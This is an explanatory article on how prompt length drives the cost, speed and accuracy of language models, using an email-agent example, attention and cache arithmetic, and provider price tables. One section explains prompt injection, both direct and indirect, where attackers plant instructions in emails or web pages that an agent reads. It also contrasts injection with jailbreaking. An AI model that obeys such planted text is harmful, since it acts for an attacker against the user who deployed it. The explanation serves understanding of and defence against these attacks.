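# How context length affects cost, speed, accuracy and prompt injection in language models

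## What fills a prompt and how a model reads it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anything else the model uses to answer has to be in the text it receives, which is called the context. Early GPT-style models accepted a context of one or two thousand tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than an English word. The leading models of late 2026 accept about a million, which can hold a large codebase or a year of correspondence. A longer context takes longer to process, costs more, sometimes makes the answer worse, and gives outsiders more places to plant text that the model may treat as an instruction.

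### The contents of one request

Suppose someone asks an email agent to find the date a landlord proposed for an inspection and reply accepting it. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools, such as a mail search, and act on the results over several steps. The user typed one sentence, but the program sends the model far more text. The token counts below are invented, but the categories are typical. "Operator" means the company or developer that runs the agent.

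| Part of the context | In this example | Who wrote it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions on the agent's role and on when to ask for confirmation | Operator | 2,000 |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of the mail search, calendar and send functions | Operator | 6,000 |
| Retrieved documents | The user's own notes about the flat, which a search step fetched | User | 8,000 |
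| Earlier turns | The morning's exchange, including a 5,000-token web page the agent opened | User, model and the page's author | 9,000 |
| User message | The request about the landlord | User | 30 |
| Tool results | Forty emails that match the search | Anyone who has the address | 25,000 |

A coding agent's prompt has much the same layout, with source files and test logs in place of emails. IBM's *Context window management*, the guide to a coding agent called Bob, starts its list of what takes up space with the system prompt and the tool definitions. The list also includes descriptions of any outside tools the user has connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for plugging tools into agents). All of this takes up room whatever the user asks. Providers sometimes add their own text too. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some related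 models receive a short notice after each tool call with the number of tokens they have left.

### Why the program sends the history again

A model's weights do not change while it answers, and it retains nothing from one request to the next. AI Primer's *Context Windows*, an introduction for product staff, gives the example of a model that has no record of a conversation held five minutes earlier in another browser tab. The program therefore has to supply the earlier conversation with each request. Anthropic describes the input at each turn as all the previous conversation plus the new message.

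Tool calls add to the number of requests. In the example, the first request holds about 25,000 tokens, everything in the table except the emails. The model responds by calling the mail search. The program runs the search, then sends a second request with the same 25,000 tokens, the call, and the 25,000 tokens of results. The model writes the reply and calls the send function, and the program sends a third request of slightly over 50,000 tokens to tell the model that the message went out. Across the three requests, the model reads about 125,000 tokens to act on one sentence, and the provider may bill for the repeated parts each time.

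Some products appear to remember their users because they store notes outside the model and paste them into later prompts. Some providers also keep the conversation on their own servers, so the program has to send only the latest message. The earlier text still has to be in the model's context to affect the answer.

Text that enters a session therefore tends to stay in it. The web page from the morning is still there when the user asks about the landlord, and thirty steps later, unless something removes it. As of June 2026, however, Anthropic's interface automatically dropped the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns, except in the middle of a tool call. Chat applications can also drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive, an approach called "first in, first out".

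### Tokens and the context window

A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in the company's Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. At that rate, the second request in the example is between 30,000 and 40,000 words. This estimate is for English prose, and the ratio can be quite different for program code and other languages. Each family of models also has its own vocabulary of tokens, so the same file can have a different number of tokens in different families.

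The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all four current Claude models, from the expensive Fable 5.2 to the cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory, lists the same figure for the version that followed in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon accepts 1,048,576, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

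These totals overstate how much text a user can put in, because the answer has to fit in the same window. OpenAI divides its 1,050,000 tokens into at most 922,000 of input and 128,000 of output. On Gemini 4 Argon, the input, the model's reasoning and the output share a single allowance. Claude models from the 4.5 generation onward accept a request whose input and maximum output together exceed the window, but the answer breaks off if it reaches the limit. Older Claude models reject such a request by default.

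A product may also set a lower limit than the model does. IBM, for example, caps a task in Bob at 270,000 tokens. Agent programs often reserve a little of the model's window, according to Software Mansion's *Threads, context, and caching*.

### Attention, prefill and decode

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (eighty, in a typical model with 70 billion weights). The operation that matters most for context length is attention, which lets a layer use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and gives each earlier token an attention weight, which is large for a close match and near zero for a poor one. The layer then adds up the earlier tokens' values, each multiplied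 by its attention weight, and passes the result on. In the landlord example, the "it" of "accept it" might draw heavily on the word "date" and hardly at all on the web page from the morning.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Its key and value therefore don't change when more text follows, so the model can store them in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of how systems manage this cache, describes two stages in serving a request. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, fills the cache and produces its first output token. The model compares every token in the prompt with every token before it, so the attention work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Each attention operation requires about half a million comparisons for a prompt of 1,000 tokens,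 about two million for 2,000 tokens, and about 1.25 billion for the 50,000 tokens of the email request.

The second stage is decode, in which the model produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. At each step, the model computes one new query, compares it with all the keys in the cache, and adds one new key and value to each layer's cache. The attention work for each output token is therefore proportional to the current context length. A token takes about 50,000 comparisons at the start of the reply to the landlord and about 50,500 after 500 tokens. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values for the entire prompt at every step.

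The two stages also strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill handles many tokens in parallel, and its speed usually depends on how fast the processor can calculate. Decode does little calculation per step but has to read the whole cache from memory each time, so memory speed often limits it. Li and colleagues put the cache at about 40 gibibytes for a single request with a 128,000-token prompt in a 70-billion-weight model.

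The square law applies only to the attention part of prefill. The remaining work in each layer grows in proportion to prompt length and makes up most of the total for short prompts, so doubling a short prompt increases the total work by much less than a factor of four. The law also holds only for plain attention, in which each token can draw on all earlier ones. Together AI's *context windows*, the documentation of a company that hosts open models, points out that a model such as DeepSeek-V4 could not run efficiently with a million-token window on plain attention alone. Such models use variants that need less computation. In one of them, sliding-window attention, each token draws only on a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Outsiders usually cannot tell which variant a closed commercial model uses, so measuring such a model's performance is more useful than calculating it from the square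 law.

The provider can also keep the cache after the request ends. In prompt caching, if the next request opens with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the stored keys and values for those tokens and runs prefill only on the rest. This is not memory in the ordinary sense, because everything reused from the cache is also in the new prompt. If one token near the top changes, the model has to process everything from that token onward again.

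### Instructions and data in one stream

As Software Mansion explains, the agent program turns the whole thread into one input string, so the model doesn't receive the separate rows and authors shown in the table of the email request. Special markers in the string show where a system prompt ends or a tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model's layers process them like any other token. Developers train models to give the operator's and the user's instructions priority over text from a tool, but the training produces only a tendency. Nothing in the attention mechanism prevents a sentence in the thirty-first email from influencing the next action as strongly as a sentence in the system prompt.

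In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in untrusted content so that the model follows them instead of its real task. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the operator or the user could have written. In the example, any of the forty emails could contain a passage written for the agent rather than the inbox's owner.

The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in September 2022, in a blog post titled *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had just shown publicly that text typed into an application built on GPT-3 could override the developer's instructions. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form and the site runs them. A program can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models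 have no equivalent separation.

Goodside's examples were of direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application and overrides the operator's instructions. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. In this form, the attacker plants text in a web page or a message, and the agent fetches it while working for an honest user. Indirect injection matters more for context length, since most of what makes an agent's context long is text the agent has fetched.

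Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In jailbreaking, a user tries to make the model break its own rules, for instance by producing material its developer trained it to refuse. This doesn't require a third party or an untrusted document. An indirect injection can succeed without breaking any such rule. An email agent is allowed to send emails, for example, and the harm comes from an attacker, rather than the user, requesting one. The techniques overlap, and an attacker can use a jailbreak inside an injection, but a model that resists one well may still be weak against the other.

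### Four quantities that people confuse

A "long" context may refer to any of four numbers. One is the size of the window, which is a property of the model or product. In the example, it is a million tokens if the agent runs on a current Claude model. Another is the number of tokens the request uses, about 50,000 in the example, or a twentieth of the window. Delay and cost depend chiefly on this second number, and the unused part of the window adds no cost.

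Far fewer tokens matter to the task. The landlord's email might be 600 tokens, and adding the user's sentence, the relevant lines of the system prompt and the definition of the send function brings the total to perhaps 1,000. Usage displays don't show this number, and for harder tasks it may be impossible to know in advance. Untrusted sources supply 30,000 tokens, 25,000 from the emails and 5,000 from the morning's web page.

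These four quantities can change independently. If a better search returned only the landlord's email, the request would shrink to about 25,600 tokens and the untrusted part to 5,600, while the window and the relevant tokens stayed the same. A programmer who loads 500,000 tokens of code that the firm wrote itself has a very long context with little or no untrusted text. A short email from a stranger adds few tokens, but all of them are untrusted. Relevant tokens can also be untrusted, as they are in the landlord's email, so the agent cannot do its job if it leaves out everything that outsiders wrote.

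## Estimating the delay a long prompt adds

The wait for an answer is roughly the time to first token plus the number of output tokens times the time per output token. A long prompt increases both the time to first token and the time per output token, but in different ways. Time to first token covers prefill, along with any queueing, network time and loading of stored data. Time per output token depends on decode. Anyone can estimate both times for an open model from a few published facts about the model and the hardware, but for a closed model they have to be measured.

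### Prefill arithmetic

During prefill, every token passes through the model's weights. The research organisation Epoch AI counts one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so n tokens take 2·N·n operations in a model with N weights. If a model routes each token through only part of its weights, N is the number of weights each token uses.

Attention requires additional operations. In each layer, comparing a query with one key takes about 2·d operations, where d is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents a token). Adding in the matching value takes another 2·d. A prompt of n tokens has about n²/2 query-key pairs, so attention needs about 2·n²·d operations per layer, or 2·n²·d·L in a model with L layers.

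These two amounts are equal at n = N/(d·L). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments below, has 8.03 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, so for this model they are equal at about 61,000 tokens. Well below that length, delay grows almost in proportion to prompt length. For example, going from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the work by 2.15. Doubling a 61,000-token prompt triples the work, and doubling a 500,000-token prompt nearly quadruples it.

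Dividing the number of operations by the hardware's speed gives the delay in seconds. The table uses a speed of 400 trillion operations a second, which is plausible for one H100, Nvidia's widely used data-centre GPU.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Work in the weights (trillion operations) | Work in attention (trillion operations) | Prefill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.04 s |
| 10,000 | 161 | 26 | 0.5 s |
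| 50,000 | 803 | 655 | 3.6 s |
| 100,000 | 1,606 | 2,621 | 11 s |
| 500,000 | 8,030 | 65,536 | 184 s |

The assumed speed is the least reliable part of such an estimate, because hardware rarely runs at a constant rate. Someone with access to the machine can replace it with measurements from a few calibration runs. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching*, fitted a formula that predicts prefill time from the tokens processed, the attention work and the mix of requests. On new test requests, its predictions were off by an average of 4.6% for a model with 8 billion weights and 2.2% for one with 32 billion.

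### Measured delays in commercial models

Epoch AI timed several OpenAI and Anthropic models on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. The prompts were mostly text from Project Gutenberg, and the models had to reply with the single word "OK", without reasoning first. Epoch AI then fitted a curve to each model's results, the sum of a fixed delay, a term proportional to the prompt length and a term proportional to the square of that length. The table shows the times to first token calculated from these curves, or from straight lines for the two Claude models.

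| Model | 100,000 tokens | 250,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 s | 2.5 s | 5.4 s | 11.2 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.9 s | 4.1 s | 9.0 s | 18.0 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 s | 7.3 s | 14.6 s | 27.3 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8 s | 3.7 s | 7.0 s | 11.5 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8 s | 7.1 s | 12.5 s | 20.1 s |

The OpenAI curves clearly bend upwards. An extra 10,000 tokens adds 0.07 seconds to Terra's delay at a length of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. The same increase adds 0.13 seconds to Sonnet 5's delay at either length. Opus 5's results are much noisier, and they fit a straight line but don't rule out a moderate bend.

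Even so, the square law predicts these models' delays poorly. Terra's delay grows 8.7-fold from 100,000 to 850,000 tokens, about as much as the prompt, whereas pure square growth would be 72-fold. The squared part of Terra's curve overtakes the proportional part only at about 690,000 tokens. The arithmetic above, which assumes plain attention, gives a crossover at 61,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and about 108,000 for the 70-billion-weight version. OpenAI therefore probably uses, in many layers, a form of attention that needs less computation, as it did in its open gpt-oss models, although other overheads that grow with the prompt could explain part of the gap.

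A new version can also change how the delay grows with prompt length, so the faster model at one length may be slower at another. GPT-6.1 Sol is slower than GPT-6 Sol at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds against 1.3) but faster at 850,000 (15.1 seconds against 17.4).

None of these figures include the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. A reasoning model may stream its first reasoning token quickly but still keep the user waiting for an answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that times commercial models, therefore lists a separate "time to first answer token" in its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*.

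### Decode and the size of the cache

At each decode step, the hardware reads the model's weights and the whole KV cache from memory, so the time per output token is roughly their combined size divided by the memory bandwidth.

For each token in the context, the cache takes up 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel copies of the attention operation, each working on its own slice of the token's numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, eight KV heads of size 128, and two bytes per number, so its cache takes up 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token. The 50,000-token email request from the previous section would fill 6.6 GB, and 500,000 tokens would fill about 66 GB, slightly more than four times the size of the weights.

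Yao, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *VeriCache* how context length affects output speed on an H100, which reads about 3,000 GB a second. They used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a million-token window. With 5,000 tokens of context, the hardware reads 16 GB of weights and 0.6 GB of cache for each output token, which takes about 5 milliseconds. With 500,000 tokens, it takes about 25 milliseconds, so 100 tokens of output take 2.5 seconds instead of half a second. Each output token therefore takes five times as long with a hundred times more context, a much smaller effect than on prefill. The cache reaches the size of the weights at about 122,000 tokens, and up to that point each output token takes at most about twice as long as with an empty context.

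A 500-token reply to the email request would take about 7.4 seconds on this model, with 3.6 seconds for prefill and 3.8 for decode. A shorter reply would reduce the decode time, and a shorter prompt would reduce mainly the prefill time.

### Why long requests cost more to serve

Providers usually group requests into a batch. At each step, the hardware reads the weights once and produces one token for every request in the batch. But each request needs its own cache, and all the caches must fit in the memory not used by the weights.

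Yao and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen-32B, an open model whose weights take up about 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB. By their estimate, a request with 2,000 tokens of context needs 0.3 GB of cache, so about 50 fit in the remaining space. A request with 100,000 tokens needs 15 GB, and only one fits. (The cache formula gives an even larger figure for this model, about 26 GB at two bytes per number, in which case not even one would fit.)

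In both cases the hardware reads nearly 80 GB per step, which takes about 26 milliseconds. A user would see tokens arrive at about the same speed, but each step produces 50 tokens in one case and only one token for the long request. The long request therefore uses about 50 times as much machine time per output token. A provider can make more room by spreading a large model over several GPUs, but the extra GPUs cost money.

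When requests are batched, a user's speed also depends on the length of other users' contexts. Ma and colleagues predicted the duration of a decode step as a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the total context length of the requests in the batch. Their predictions were off by 2% to 3% on average.

### Reusing a stored prefix

Prompt caching saves the most prefill work when the new part of the prompt is short. In the email example, the third request repeats about 50,000 tokens and adds perhaps 500. On Llama-3.1-8B, prefilling only the new part takes about a seventieth of the operations needed to prefill the full prompt.

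The saving is smaller when the new part is long, because the new tokens still have to attend to the stored ones. The second request in the example reuses 25,000 tokens and adds 25,000 tokens of emails. Caching half the prompt reduces the work by only about 39%.

Agents' requests usually benefit from caching. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed traces of real agent workloads and found that 80.6% of requests reused at least 90% of their prompt, 8.3% reused less than 5%, and only 11.1% fell in between. The median gap between requests in the same session was 21 seconds, and 90% came within about two minutes. If a user leaves for an hour, the first answer after they return may be much slower, because the provider may have deleted the cache.

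GPU memory is too small to hold the caches of many sessions, so providers move them to the server's ordinary memory, to solid-state drives (SSDs) or to remote storage, and load them back when needed. Loading saves time only if it is faster than prefill. For Llama-3.1-8B at the speed assumed above, recomputing a short prefix takes about 40 microseconds per token. Loading the cache, at 128 KiB per token, takes just as long at 3.3 GB a second, so over a slower connection it is faster to recompute a short prefix. For a 100,000-token prefix, the break-even speed falls to 1.2 GB a second, because recomputing takes longer per token as the prefix grows and loading does not.

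Real systems operate close to this limit. Yao and colleagues estimate that loading Qwen-32B's cache from Amazon's S3 storage service, at about 3 GB a second, takes half a second for 10,000 tokens and 5 seconds for 100,000. Those times match or exceed the prefill time that loading the cache should save. *Tutti* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 64,000-token prompts, with three quarters of each prompt in the cache. Loading the cache from the server's memory was nearly as fast as having it on the GPU, but when the cache was on SSDs, the GPU spent over 70% of the time waiting.

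The drives could read up to 29 GB a second, but loading was slowed because serving software stores the cache in many small, scattered pieces, and fetching each one takes time. Between December 2025 and March 2026, new versions of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, made prefill so much faster that loading the cache from SSDs, previously worthwhile, became slower than recomputing it. Qiu and colleagues' system lets the GPU fetch the pieces directly in bulk. Under strict limits on delay, it cut time to first token by 78% compared with the best existing SSD method.

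### Waiting behind other people's prompts

Prefill for one user can slow decoding for everyone else on the same GPU. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), using an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B for 200 users at once. A new prompt of 1,024 tokens slowed decoding for the other users by about 48%, while the same number of tokens continuing a cached conversation slowed it by only about 2%. New prompts of 32,000 tokens made decoding three or four times slower, while continuations slowed it by less than 25% even at 64,000 tokens.

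A provider can reduce the problem by splitting a long prefill into chunks and running decode steps between them, which spreads out the interruption without removing it. Many large providers now run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. This keeps long prefills from interrupting answers already in progress, but the system has to send the KV cache over the network, and may have to do so at every turn of a long conversation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the cache is about 256 MB for every 2,000 tokens. Li and colleagues propose running short continuations on the decode GPU that already holds the cache, and report that this cut time to first token by about 68% from the second turn onward.

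Requests also queue for prefill. In the simplest textbook queueing model, the average wait equals one request's processing time when the machine is busy half the time, and nine times that when it is busy 90% of the time. Zou and colleagues replayed two hour-long traces on a cluster that always sent a session back to the machine holding its cache. Queueing accounted for 0.7 of the 2.8 seconds to first token at 29% average utilisation, and 2.7 of the 5.5 seconds at 45%. Other machines were often idle while requests waited for the one with their cache. The prefill calculation therefore gives a lower bound, and the real delay can be several times as long at busy times.

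### Attention designs that weaken the link

Most work on long contexts tries to avoid looking at every token, because that is slow. Grouped-query attention is the mildest such measure. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only eight KV heads, because four query heads share each set of keys and values. This makes the KV cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be, which speeds up decode and leaves room for larger batches, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons in prefill.

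Linear attention and related recurrent designs replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token, so the work grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. The summary cannot keep every detail, and these models are weak at reproducing exact text from much earlier. Developers therefore mix in some layers of full attention. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear layers for every full one, which divides the squared part of the work by four. In a model like Llama-3.1-8B, that would move the crossover from 61,000 tokens to about 245,000.

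Such hybrids may lose some accuracy on harder tasks. The Chinese developer MiniMax used a hybrid for its M1 model but went back to full attention for M2. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues report in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that hybrid versions of M2 matched full attention on standard benchmarks but, at larger scale, did clearly worse on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The software for caching and serving hybrids was also less mature. Ramirez and colleagues work for Subquadratic, which sells a competing design, but their interest doesn't change the fact that MiniMax went back to full attention.

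In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. A sliding window selects them by position, so it misses anything important further back. Newer designs select by content, which requires searching the context first. DeepSeek V4 does this with a small component called an indexer, which searches a compressed version of the context. The computation for this search still grows with the square of the context length, but with a much smaller constant.

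Subquadratic says its SubQ models avoid this too, because the work of both the search and the attention grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Its *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 575 times less attention work than full attention at 4 million tokens. It gives a time to first token of 10.3 seconds for 1 million tokens and 45 seconds for 4 million, which is close to proportional.

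However, Savant's speed gain over other commercial models is far smaller than a factor of 575. Extending Epoch AI's curves slightly, to a million tokens, gives 13.4 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 14.2 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differ, but it shows that a large saving in attention may give users a much smaller speed advantage when the rest of the computation remains and competitors have also made attention more efficient. Savant has a clearer advantage in prompt length, since it accepts 4 million tokens.

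The company reports that Savant scored 92.6% at 4 million tokens on RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining facts in long texts. Savant scored 84.5% on a test of reasoning across documents, slightly above Claude Sonnet 5.5's 82.2%, but it scored lower than Sonnet on software engineering (66.4% against 71.0%) and financial tasks (52.2% against 64.8%). The models also differ in size and training, so these gaps can't be attributed to attention alone.

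Independent checks of SubQ have focused on accuracy more than speed. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* reports that the data company Appen verified that model's benchmark scores. It also reports a 56-fold speedup at a million tokens, but only for a single attention layer, not a whole request. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) ranks another of the company's models first, by one point, on a test of choosing between options. It reports the model's cost but not its delay at different prompt lengths. Savant's delays are the company's own figures, so a buyer should time the model before relying on them.

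### Compressing the cache

A provider can also shrink the KV cache of an existing model by dropping the entries that seem least important or storing the numbers with fewer bits. This speeds up decode and loading, and makes room for larger batches. It does little to speed up the prefill of a new prompt, since the model usually has to compute the cache before the provider can compress it.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. Yao and colleagues used KVzip, a method that drops cache entries, to shrink a coding model's cache to a quarter of its original size. A lenient score that counts overlapping words stayed above 75% of its original level. But the share of code changes in a valid format fell almost to zero, and the share of tool calls that were exactly right fell below 10% of its original level.

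Small errors add up over a long output. At each step, the compressed model gave the token that the full model would have written about 98% of its original probability. After 250 tokens, the compressed model was about 400 times less likely than the full model to produce the same text. These errors can matter more in code, where a single wrong character can break a program, than in a summary, which can be worded in many ways.

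A smaller cache does not guarantee a matching gain in speed. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compared four methods on two small open models and found that the compression ratio predicted performance poorly. The four-bit version of KIVI, which stores numbers with fewer bits, kept quality most stable. SnapKV, which drops entries, produced the most output per second on long contexts. A method that merges similar entries did very well on some question-answering tasks and poorly on others.

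Lossless compression is possible, but its gains are smaller. Most numbers in a cache have similar magnitudes, so *KVSeal* (Liang and Mi, 2026) stores their exponents in four bits instead of eight. This made the cache about 1.3 times smaller and decoding up to 1.19 times faster. VeriCache uses lossy compression, but only for drafting. The model writes a stretch of tokens from the compressed cache, checks them all at once against the full cache, and corrects the first mistake. Yao and colleagues report up to four times the throughput of an uncompressed system, with identical text.

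Customers of a commercial model usually can't tell whether the provider compresses the cache. If a model's tool calls begin to fail in long sessions, compression is one of several possible causes.

### Measuring the delay

Published figures are a useful first estimate, but they come from other prompts, regions and times of day. Artificial Analysis, for example, tests prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens from a single data-centre region. Since November 2026, its output speed has also included the wait for the first token, so it no longer shows decode speed alone. A short test of one's own takes care of most of this:

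1. Choose four or five prompt lengths that cover actual use, and fill them with the kind of text the application handles. Take the token counts from the provider's usage report.
2. Fix the output length, say at 200 tokens, and turn reasoning off if the model allows it. Otherwise, record the time to the first answer token as well.
3. For a cold cache, put a new random number near the top of every prompt, so that the provider can't reuse what follows. For a warm cache, send a prompt once and then again with a different last line. Check the reported number of cached tokens each time.
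4. Send the different lengths in random order and at several times of day, so that a busy hour doesn't affect only the long prompts.
5. Record the time to first token, and the time from the first token to the last divided by the number of output tokens minus one. This is the time per output token.
6. Report the median and the 95th percentile (the delay that 95% of requests stay within) separately for cold and warm caches.

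Epoch AI changed the third step by putting a fixed opening of about 2,000 cached tokens before the random number. On Sonnet 5, this reduced the typical scatter at 100,000 tokens from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds, perhaps because the provider then sent all the requests to the same machines.

Estimating the 95th percentile takes many more requests than estimating the median. Epoch AI sent between 5 and 14 requests per length for its four main models, which was enough to fit a curve but too few to show much about the slowest answers. A usable figure takes at least about 100 requests per length, since only five of them lie beyond the 95th percentile. At 500,000 tokens each, 100 requests use 50 million tokens for a single row of results, so it makes sense to test the longest prompts less often and treat their 95th percentile as approximate.

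## Calculating the bill for a long prompt

Providers charge for every token a model reads or writes, at rates they publish in dollars per million tokens. They discount text that they have kept in a cache from an earlier request, so one long prompt often has several rates. The bill for a request has four parts:

cost = uncached input × input rate + cache writes × write rate + cache reads × read rate + output × output rate

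A cache write is text that the provider processes and stores, and a cache read is stored text that it reuses. The provider bills each input token at only one of the three input rates (ordinary, cache write or cache read). OpenAI points out that the write rate replaces the ordinary input rate.

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens for uncached input, $10 for a cache write that lasts five minutes, $0.20 for a cache read and $40 for output. The email agent's second request repeats 25,000 tokens, adds 25,000 tokens of emails and produces a 500-token reply. Reading the repeated tokens from the cache costs half a cent, writing the emails to it costs 25 cents and the reply costs 2 cents, for a total of 27.5 cents. Without caching, the request would cost 42 cents.

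Each response includes a usage report with these counts, but the field names can be misleading. In one of Anthropic's sample reports, the field for input tokens shows 105 for a prompt of 14,573 tokens. The other 14,468 appear in separate fields for cache reads and writes.

### A session of twenty requests

The bill for a session is the total for all its requests. An agent sends its history again with each request, so this total grows much faster than the prompt. Suppose the first request has 10,000 input tokens and each later one adds another 10,000 from new messages, tool results and the model's earlier answers. The twentieth request has 200,000 input tokens, but by then the agent has sent 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 2.1 million, in total. In general, if the first request has *a* input tokens and each later one adds *a* more, *n* requests add up to *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

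At Fable 5.2's rates, that input costs $16.80 without caching. With caching, the provider writes each token to the cache once and reads it in every later request. Writing 200,000 tokens costs $2.00 and reading 1.9 million costs $0.38, for a total of $2.38.

Caching also slows the growth of the bill. Doubling a session from twenty such requests to forty nearly quadruples the uncached cost, to $65.60, but slightly more than doubles the cached cost, to $5.56. The cost of cache reads still grows with the square of the number of requests, but reads are so cheap that their cost would not reach that of the writes until the 101st request, by which point the prompt would be too long for the model's window.

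### Rates of the main models

The table shows rates per million tokens in early December 2026. Cache rates are for the shortest cache lifetime on offer. The rates come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud and, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's developer price list. The long-prompt rates for GPT-6 Astra are the ones OpenAI published in September.

| Model and prompt length | Uncached input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
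|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, over 100,000 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra, up to 272,000 | $10 | $12.50 | $1 | $50 |
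| GPT-6 Astra, over 272,000 | $20 | $25 | $2 | $75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | same as input | $0.20 | $20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 200,000 | $2 | same as input | $0.20 | $12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 200,000 | $4 | same as input | $0.40 | $18 |

Input for the twenty-request session would cost the following on some of these models, before any storage fee:

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
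|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $21.00 | $4.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $16.80 | $2.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $16.80 | $2.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $8.40 | $1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.20 | $0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.83 | $0.15 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input rate, so the whole difference in cost between them comes from cache reads. The comparison assumes equal token counts, so a buyer should first count the tokens of a typical document with each model.

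### Price steps for long prompts

Long requests take more machine time to serve, but providers differ on whether to charge extra. Anthropic charges a single rate up to a million tokens for most of its recent Claude models, so a token costs the same in a 900,000-token request as in a 9,000-token one. It dropped its surcharge for long prompts in March 2026. In *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, Willison (2026) was surprised by the change because OpenAI and Google both kept their surcharges. The cheap Haiku 5.5 is an exception, with rates that rise fivefold above 100,000 tokens.

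When a prompt crosses a pricing threshold, the higher rates apply to the whole request, including the tokens below the threshold. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates and raises its output rate by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens. A prompt of 272,000 uncached tokens therefore costs $2.72, and adding one more token raises the cost to $5.44. A prompt of 300,000 tokens costs $6.00, but if the task can be divided, splitting it into two prompts of 150,000 tokens reduces the total to $3.00.

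Cached text also counts towards the threshold. Anthropic measures a Haiku 5.5 prompt by all its input tokens, including cache reads and writes, and prices each request separately. An agent can therefore cross the threshold even when almost all of its prompt is cached, but its earlier requests keep their lower price. In the twenty-request session on Haiku, the first ten requests cost 1.7 cents with caching and the last ten cost 13.5 cents. A request's output doesn't count towards its length, but it usually becomes part of the next prompt. Deleting old text to stay under a threshold can cost more than it saves, because the provider may have to write much of the cache again.

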